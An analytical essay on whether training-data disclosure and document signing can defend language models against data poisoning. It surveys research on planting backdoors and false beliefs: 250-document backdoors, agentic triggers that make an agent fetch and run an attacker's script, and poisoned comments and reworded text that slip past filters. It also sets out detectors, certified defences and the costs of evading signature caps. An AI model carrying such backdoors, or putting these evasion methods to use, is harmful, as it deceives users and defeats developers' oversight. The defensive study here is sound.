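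AB 2013 sets no penalties, but California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The AI developer xAI has sued, arguing that the law compels speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. The brief described on the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page supports California on the ground that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems.

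### What outsiders can check in the filings

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search in January 2026 for the summaries of training content required in Europe. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper graded five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft had replied that it follows the laws on personal information.

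These grades measure how well developers filled in the form. The evaluators had no training data to check the answers against. Bria, an image model, received full marks for transparency on all its data sources, partly because Bria AI says it uses only licensed data, and the Commission asks very little about licensed data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement started. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September, the day before the model's release. This second summary names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. Its most specific answer is about synthetic data, which OpenAI generated with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among other models. Someone who found a planted behaviour in GPT-5.5 would therefore have reason to look for it in GPT-6 Astra too.

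The Commission's template asks for a list of domain names in the form "example.com", but OpenAI gives kinds of website, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites. This answer looks incomplete, although OpenAI could point out that the Commission also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form".

Careful readers can at least check the answers against one another. OpenAI states that it used public image, audio and video datasets but names none. If that is correct, no single dataset exceeded 3 per cent of the public data of its type. The smallest possible number of image datasets would then be

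1 / 0.03 ≈ 33.3, rounded up to 34

and the same goes for audio and video. A company as large as OpenAI might well have used that many, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask for the list.

The dates are also puzzling. OpenAI says its crawling ran from March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the start of data collection at about 2018. The 2013 date may refer to old pages or to archives that someone else collected, but nobody outside the company can tell.

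The clinic could check its server logs for visits from GPTBot and search Common Crawl's public index for the burns article. Neither check would establish that the article passed OpenAI's filters and was used to train the model.

OpenAI's Californian summary is harder still to check, because it is a single short page for all the company's systems and names no dataset. OpenAI states that it uses trillions of tokens from public sources, partners, users and human trainers, along with synthetic data, and that some of the material may be under copyright. That description would fit almost any large developer. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes the company's data in similarly broad terms, as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary.

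The law firm Goodwin (2026) finds Anthropic's disclosure more structured than OpenAI's and expects other developers to base their own on these first examples. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's disclosure, citing its formatting. Formatting is weak evidence, but if Johnston is right, Anthropic skipped the reflection that Gebru and colleagues considered the main benefit for a dataset's creators.

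### Planted documents, liability and withdrawal

Even a perfect card describes a collection as a whole, so it can't reveal a few hundred planted documents. In Olmo 3's main mix, 300 documents would be fewer than one in ten million, and an honest maintainer wouldn't know they were there. A dishonest maintainer can leave out anything, because the card contains only the maintainer's own claims. Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets are not intended for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains.

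Supporters of cards reply that a written statement creates liability. A company that files a European summary of its data must report accurately and in good faith or risk a large fine, while one that publishes nothing can't be caught in a false statement. Signing and dating the summary would make it better evidence of what the company claimed.

Liability also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Mahari and colleagues think that copyright disputes discourage developers from acknowledging their sources, because naming a dataset gives potential claimants evidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a representative of OpenAI urged the state's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. A vague summary is therefore legally safest for a company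 unless regulators punish vagueness. The AI Office's response to answers like OpenAI's list of website types will probably affect the quality of later filings more than any change to the template.

Cards can also help people respond after someone finds bad data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a huge index of captioned images, included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that maintained the index, took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had named LAION's data in their model's documentation, so outsiders knew immediately, without needing a signature, that the discovery affected it. But withdrawing the index did not remove copies that people had already downloaded or change models that developers had already trained.

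For this to work with text, developers would have to name their sources more precisely. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra's data includes text from Common Crawl, without naming the releases. If someone found poisoned medical pages in one month's release, outsiders could not tell whether the model had learned from them. They could if a bill of materials named each release and gave its hash. But it would not have helped anyone find the poisoned pages. The Stanford researchers found the links in LAION-5B by examining the data itself.

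## The case for inspecting text and models instead of sources

Critics of provenance can point to the LAION case too, because somebody made the discovery by looking at the data. They argue that a respectable origin doesn't make a document true. Even PubMed, the index of medical research, includes treatments that better evidence has since replaced, as the news site TechSpot points out. Attackers also take over good sources, as they did with TanStack and XZ Utils. Since almost all existing web text is unsigned, a developer who wants billions of documents needs a way to judge unsigned ones anyway. Critics would rather spend the effort on judging the text and checking the trained model.

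### Five dollars' worth of false medicine

Alber, Yang and colleagues found that very little false text can make a medical model dangerous, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their study in *Nature Medicine*.

The researchers started with The Pile, a public training corpus, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 per cent of the corpus's documents mentioned these topics. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them. TechSpot reports that the resulting models gave more harmful answers on those topics and on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

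The researchers then tested a smaller dose, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent, according to the passage quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. For Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same share would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. These prices cover only generating the articles. An attacker would also have to get them online and into a crawl, perhaps by hiding them in a page's code where visitors can't see them, a method that NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes.

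The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, probably because each benchmark has a fixed set of questions from across medicine, and few of them involve the claims that the poison changed. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance can't be the main sign that a model is safe. Neither changing the prompts nor training the models further on instructions undid the damage.

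Checking the models' answers worked better. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer, compares the answer's claims with a knowledge graph, and flags any claims that the graph doesn't support. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as relations between terms, such as "cool water treats burns". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this method caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Its combined score for catches and false alarms was 85.7 per cent, which implies that roughly one warning in five was wrong.

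This is a good result for a program that runs on ordinary computers and works with any model. But the team tested it on answers, and screening a whole corpus would be a much larger job with many more false alarms. The graph also needs to contain the disputed fact. If it records only that cool water treats burns, it can't help distinguish an article that recommends 20 minutes of cooling from one that recommends 2.

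### Poisoned comments in an ordinary pipeline

Developers already filter web text, mostly for quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this filtering keeps out poison that attackers post as comments on other people's websites.

They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In their stored copies, they replaced the real comments with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the pages through text extraction and the filters used for Olmo 3. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. Rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses then passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of the rest. Together, the three filters let through about 5.5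 per cent. The chance that a poisoned comment could be placed on a page and reach the corpus was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

The filters removed about 95 per cent of the pages, but they also removed about 93 per cent when the pages kept their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference. The high removal rate is therefore not evidence of a strong defence. The classifier rates whether a page reads like good text, which doesn't separate fluent false statements from true ones.

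Deduplication had no effect on whether the comments survived, because two different pages with the same comment aren't copies of each other. The Olmo team also removes repeated strings, which might catch a long comment pasted in thousands of places, but an attacker could have a chatbot reword each copy.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude poison such as nonsense strings, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. This is expected, because a good rewriter preserves the meaning of the text.

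### Filters that look for poison

A filter designed to find poison can do far better. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested two kinds on fine-tuning datasets. One compares each word's frequency with its frequency in a reference dataset, and the other has a chatbot judge the examples. The table gives the share of poisoned examples each filter caught, and whether the researchers had told it about the attack.

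| Poison | Filter knew the attack | Word frequency | Chatbot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger word | No | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Dataset about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary answers that make a model favour the UK | Yes | 5.4% | 5.8% |

The first three rows show some of the best recent results for detecting poison before training. In another test, the judge found every example of two hidden codes without removing any clean text. Inspection is therefore likely to catch poison that uses a strange trigger or an obvious theme.

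Draganov and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to avoid both. A model with a hidden preference for some subject writes short answers to everyday questions, and the attacker removes every answer that seems to mention the subject. The remaining answers cover things like temperature conversions. Models trained on them still pick up the preference, even if they come from a different company than the first model.

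Catching 5.8 per cent is no better than chance, because a version of the judge that hadn't been told about the attack flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. After the informed judge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the UK as its favourite in 56 per cent of answers, compared with almost none after clean training. The figure was 44 per cent when another model paraphrased every answer first. None of the 11 defences reliably stopped the attack.

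The attack may be less dangerous for a web corpus than these figures suggest. In most of the experiments, every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would probably have no effect. The danger is greater for a developer who downloads a ready-made fine-tuning set from a stranger.

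### Poison without a sample of the behaviour

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. A filter that searches the data for the planted behaviour would therefore not find it.

The method uses the fact that training on any text moves a model's weights slightly in some direction, called the gradient. The team calculated the gradient that the secret would produce, then had a program search for other passages with a similar one, by maximising

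cos(g_passage, g_secret)

This is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. Poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens was enough, and the models' benchmark scores didn't noticeably change.

Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data. An owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the secret response is among the model's likeliest continuations. If the response has five tokens and the owner looks at the 20 likeliest out of a vocabulary of 49,136 at each step, an unrelated model would match all five by luck with a probability of

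(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

This has practical limits as an attack. The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, and the poisoner needs to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. A program chose the poison token by token, so the passages probably read like gibberish, and a quality filter might remove them.

Indirect poison also complicates tracing, where a developer starts from a bad answer and looks for the documents that caused it. The simplest method is to search the corpus for passages that match the answer word for word. This would find a copied falsehood about burns, but not indirect poison. Another method, which needs more compute, is to compare the gradient of the answer with those of the training documents. This should work better against indirect poison, since the attacker chose the passages because their gradients were similar, but the developer has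 to know the bad answer first.

### Searching a trained model for backdoors

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but the signs become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computation, and a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs to search.

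A backdoor that works only some of the time can be harder to find. The four best detectors in one evaluation round separated poisoned from clean language models perfectly, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger if thousands of people use the model. Clean models also set off false alarms because they learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors.

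In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for models with public weights. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised, which may include the poisoned examples (The Hacker News, 2026). It then picks out suspicious strings and scores them by how they change the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect each word. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of them (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

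The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method starts with a second model that the developer believes is clean:

1. Train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on about 10,000 harmless prompts.
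2. Give both models a wide range of new prompts.
3. Look closely at the prompts where their activations differ most.

The clean model is trained to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour on data without the trigger, so it can't learn the backdoor. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On those prompts, the two models differed by about 204 standard deviations more than they usually did on harmless ones. Prompts that came close to the trigger scored about 4. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy, where triggered prompts scored 7 and near misses scored 4.

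A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger needs test prompts that happen to come close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 5,180 prompts without telling the generator about any backdoor, but they requested a few topics close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to include such topics. That expectation is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

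None of these searches would help much with Alber and colleagues' models. Those models had no trigger, and were simply wrong about medicine.

### Training a backdoor out

Further training removes some planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one brand to its rival, and the preferred brand won 71.5 per cent of comparisons in their largest model, against 52.5 per cent in a clean one. After ordinary instruction training, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Alber and colleagues saw no such improvement with medical falsehoods, so developers can't rely on further training to remove what was planted.

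Backdoors are harder to remove. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which they survived several kinds of safety training, including one that taught the model to hide its trigger better. More specialised training helps. One method disturbs the model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance, and it removed backdoors more effectively even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

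*LLM Forensics* (2026) tried to find and turn off the part of the model that recognises a trigger, using models that switched from English to French or German after the trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the change of language. Turning off certain other features suppressed that change. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left.

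### Certified defences

Any of these methods can fail without anyone noticing. A certified defence instead proves that altering up to k training examples cannot change a particular output.

The usual method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. One altered example can affect only one model and therefore one vote. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word in "hold the burn under cool water for … minutes":

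- 14 vote for "20"
- 5 vote for "10"
- 1 votes for "2"

In the worst case, each altered example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner is therefore safe from k altered examples if

lead ≥ 2k + 1

The lead is 9, so k = 4. Four changes would leave 10 votes against 9, and a fifth could make "10" win.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this to generated text. Many changes are harmless, it noted, so a developer may only want proof that an attacker can't produce one particular bad answer. In the example, an attacker who wanted "2" would have to move seven votes, so altering up to six examples can't cause that error. Longer answers are harder to certify, since changing one word affects all the words after it.

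In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 models that voted on which software tool to use. For the typical request, an attacker would have needed to alter at least 249 examples to change the chosen tool. When they tried a real attack on groups of 20 models, voting reduced its highest success rate from 48.9 per cent to below 6 per cent.

Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. A developer could run them in parallel, but would need far more hardware. With 20 models and the basic voting method, guarantees that hold against any change covered only about six tokens when one example was altered, and less than one token on average when nine were.

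These guarantees cover only fine-tuning. All the models started from the same pretrained model, and poison already in it would affect every vote. Protecting pretraining would mean training every model from scratch on its own part of the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. Resisting that many would take a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. Each would be trained on less than 0.2 per cent of the corpus and would probably be much worse than a single model trained on all of it. Ghitu and Wicker also leave backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

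### Using origin to act on a discovery

Inspection often turns up one bad document, and the developer then has to find the others. After discovering a false article about burns, the developer can check everything else from the same website, account or signing key, and look for the date when the falsehoods began. This is especially useful if the other poisoned documents look ordinary. Draganov and colleagues, whose attack evaded every filter supplied with information about it, recommend combining provenance with checks on the dataset and the trained model.

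A document's origin can also help determine what to inspect first. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to see which comments are new.

Knowing each document's source could also improve certified defences. If a developer put all the documents from one source into the same part of the data, a hijacked website with 10,000 pages could corrupt only one vote. The guarantee would then cover a number of compromised sources instead of a number of altered documents. An attacker who controlled hundreds of separate sources would still get hundreds of votes.

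Once the developer knows which source is bad, it can leave that source out of the next corpus. Existing models trained on it may need retraining from scratch, because it is uncertain whether what they learned from it can be removed.

Much of this works without signatures, because most corpora keep each page's web address. A signature helps when a domain has changed hands, because it would let the developer withdraw the new owner's pages and keep the nurse's. But grouping by publisher does little against poisoned comments, which are scattered across thousands of legitimate websites. If the clinic's page accepted comments, its signature would cover a stranger's comment along with the nurse's advice.

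## Would signing stop manipulation on a small budget?

Whether signatures can make poisoning too expensive depends on how many documents the poisoner needs. For at least one kind of backdoor, about 250 are enough. If an attack instead took 1 per cent of the corpus, someone targeting Olmo 3's main mix would have to plant nearly 39 million documents, far beyond a small budget.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

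Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus.

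Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but they could measure it during training without first turning the model into a chatbot.

To measure it, they added the trigger to 300 prompts and looked at the perplexity of what the model wrote, which is higher the less predictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work at any size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

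250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. In fine-tuning, they taught a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text.

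The experiments don't show what happens in models with more than 13 billion parameters, or whether such backdoors survive the later training that produces a chatbot. The team tried a simple version of that training on the German backdoor, using 2,000 examples that taught the model to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared. But this test favoured the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

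### A harder target

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behavior in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. After the trigger, the agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then put them through three further stages of clean training.

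The experiment used two triggers. One was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to hide somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could already exist on a victim's own computer. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once when given the same request 32 times.

| Poisoned documents | Models tested | Requests that set off the command |
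|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five, of all sizes | 0% |
| 2,500 | Four, of all sizes | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Three, one of each size | 0.6% to 20.8% |
| About 500,000, punctuation trigger | Three, 4 billion parameters | 10.5% on average |
| About 500,000, file path trigger | Three, 4 billion parameters | 92.7% on average |

So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. The planted behaviour and the later training were both different, so this wasn't a direct replication, and either difference could explain the higher number. The results are also noisy. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command on 20.8 per cent of requests, while the larger model, trained on more clean text, did so on 0.8 per cent.

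When the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, larger models were easier to compromise. Hu and colleagues therefore expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. They also found that the poison worked best as ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note describing the command as part of a routine fix. Documents that imitated conversations with a chatbot reached only 3.2 per cent with the file path trigger. The more effective documents are also harder for filters to recognise.

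A poisoner may therefore need 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish, about 2,000 to make it produce the false vaccine claims in the medical study, and hundreds of thousands to make it reliably produce a malicious command.

### The Pravda network and live search

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots by mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, about 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and influencers. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the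 network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated them. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to the chatbots' training data. But the NewsGuard passage that Meduza (2025) quotes is about "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot looks up while it answers.

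Signing a training corpus has no effect on live search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Nobody trains and releases a new model that quickly, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching.

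A later study found much less repetition than NewsGuard had. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) used 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). The article's author also tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both answered that the claims were false.

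Alyukov and colleagues attributed the remaining references to gaps in the available information and found little evidence of deliberate manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) calls such gaps data voids, topics on which a search finds few legitimate sources. Gaps and manipulation are compatible explanations, because somebody can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes how a claim spreads through fringe websites until a chatbot searching for it finds little else. The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement, since NewsGuard asked about stories that the network had promoted. Both studies were also small.

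### Propaganda in the training data

There is some evidence that propaganda reaches training corpora too. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

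To find out whether propaganda in Common Crawl affects models, the investigators gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. They couldn't test most Pravda articles this way because those articles are newer than the model's training data. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them.

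The Pravda pages could plausibly have a small effect on future models, particularly on subjects that few other pages cover. DFRLab thinks they will almost certainly skew those models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It cites the 250-document result, but those documents trained models to produce gibberish in response to a secret trigger, and nobody has shown that 250 articles can change a model's output about Ukraine. The 40,000 pages would make up about 0.002 per cent of a single crawl. When Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, their largest model's preference for the promoted brand rose by 11 percentage points, but only 2 points remained after instruction training.

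### Poison Fountain

Some poisoners act openly. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that AI crawlers will collect it. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. Futurism quotes the project's aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and reports a member's claim that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. At the launch, it wasn't clear how many websites would join or how easily developers could filter the code out.

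General damage of this kind probably takes far more poison than a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The results roughly fitted

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Standard smooth models of training predict a = 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured value of a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. But as long as a is positive, the damage shrinks with the poisoned share, so 250 documents among billions would do almost no damage.

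If Poison Fountain needed to supply 0.1 per cent of a corpus like Olmo 3's main mix, it would have to get 3.87 million documents accepted. At ten per website, that would take 387,000 websites. It might need fewer if its supporters only wanted to make models worse at programming. Its volunteers own real websites and could sign the poisoned pages with their own keys, so a signature requirement wouldn't exclude them. The requirement might still discourage some of them, because their signatures would be evidence that they took part.

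### The price of 250 signed documents

Suppose a developer accepts only signed documents and takes at most c from each signer. If an attacker needs N documents and each signing identity costs p, the identities cost

⌈N / c⌉ × p

The brackets mean the result is rounded up, since nobody can buy part of an identity. For example, if a commercial certificate costs p = $289 and each identity is capped at ten documents, an attacker with 250 documents needs 25 certificates and pays $7,225. The table compares this with cheaper identities, assuming a domain costs $10.

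| Identity | No cap | At most 10 documents each | At most 1 document each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial certificate, $289 | $289 | $7,225 | $72,250 |
| Cheap domain with a free certificate, $10 | $10 | $250 | $2,500 |
| Free account or certificate | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without a cap, a signature requirement adds at most the price of one certificate to the cost of an attack. Even a strict cap achieves little if the developer accepts the free certificates that most websites already use. The developer would also have to decide what counts as one signer, because someone who owns a domain can create hundreds of subdomains and get a free certificate for each. If every subdomain counts separately, the whole attack costs $10.

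A cap makes more difference to attacks that need many documents. Hu and colleagues' most successful attack used 500,000, so a cap of ten would raise its cost to $14.45 million with $289 certificates, or $500,000 with $10 domains. An operation like Pravda could buy certificates for all 150 of its sites for $43,350, but with a cap of ten those sites could contribute only 1,500 documents.

These figures leave out the cost of writing the poison and getting it past the developer's filters. Neither is likely to cost much. A chatbot can write thousands of articles for a few dollars. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test drafts against them in advance.

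### What the cap does to a newspaper

The same cap would exclude almost everything published by a large honest publisher. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017 in an experiment, which suggests the site published at least that many articles in that period. A cap of ten per identity would exclude 99.995 per cent of them. HuffPost would need 19,194 identities to include them all, which would cost about $5.5 million at $289 each.

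The newspaper pays more than the attacker because the cap sets a price per document, p / c, and the newspaper has 768 times as many documents as the attacker needs. Raising the cap doesn't solve this, because HuffPost published about 2,700 articles a month, and a cap that admitted one month's output would let a single signer carry out the 250-document attack ten times.

A developer could instead set a low cap for unknown signers and a high one for established newspapers. This is probably the most workable version, but it relies on reputation to decide who gets the high cap. It also makes the keys of established publishers more valuable to thieves.

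### One attacker with many names

In a Sybil attack, one attacker pretends to be many people. Microsoft researcher John Douceur described the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which was about computer networks with nobody in charge. Such networks often protect themselves by storing a file on several machines or asking several machines the same question, but this fails if one person secretly controls most of the machines. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, for example that everyone has about the same computing power.

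Signing alone wouldn't stop manipulation on a small budget, because anybody can generate a million keys in an afternoon. Signatures can link documents signed with the same key, but they can't show that two keys belong to different people. Whoever issues the certificates has to limit how many identities one person can get. Checking passports or company registers makes extra identities harder to get, although one person can still register several companies or pay others to lend their names.

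Certified defences that group documents by source are also weak if an attacker can create sources cheaply. For example, a guarantee against ten dishonest sources has little value if creating eleven costs $110.

### Using other people's signatures

Attackers don't need identities of their own if they can get their text signed by someone else.

#### Comments and shared platforms

If a website signs its whole page again after each comment, the signature also covers text written by strangers. A poisoner who posted one comment on each of 250 such websites would stay within even a cap of one document per signer, and would pay nothing for the identities.

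Most of the effort would go into posting enough comments. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach a corpus, so getting 250 comments in would take

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages

Allowing for error, they give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated tools. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages on which they found comments. Their programs could post without logging in on their own test copy of WordPress, which used the default settings. They didn't try this on real websites, where spam filters would presumably stop many of the comments.

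The clinic could avoid the problem by signing its article separately from the comments, or by loading the comments with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it wouldn't collect the comments. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements stay out of training text for this reason. Developers could also remove comments when they extract the text, though they would lose many useful answers from real people.

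Sites made up mainly of users' contributions, such as forums and code hosts, have no such solution. If the platform signs everything with one key, a cap of ten documents per key would discard nearly all of it, while removing the cap would let in contributions from anyone. The platform could name the account behind each contribution, but then the developer would have to deal with fake accounts.

#### Stolen keys

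A thief with the clinic's key can sign false articles until somebody notices. The thief also gets whatever trust the clinic has earned, which a new certificate wouldn't provide. Stealing 25 keys might not require 25 break-ins, because many small websites rely on the same hosting companies and plug-ins. If one of those companies kept its customers' keys, a single break-in might yield hundreds. In the TanStack compromise, attackers got the project's own release system to sign for them, so they didn't need to steal a long-lived key.

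Once the theft is discovered, a developer who has recorded the signing dates can remove everything signed after it happened and keep the clinic's earlier articles.

#### Paid placement

An attacker can also pay a real publisher to carry a press release or sponsored article, as many news sites do, and the publisher's signature on it would be genuine. DFRLab found that this kind of text reaches models. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced, almost word for word, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. It also output phone numbers and web addresses from paid announcements. This shows that the model had memorised the text, which is different from adopting its opinions.

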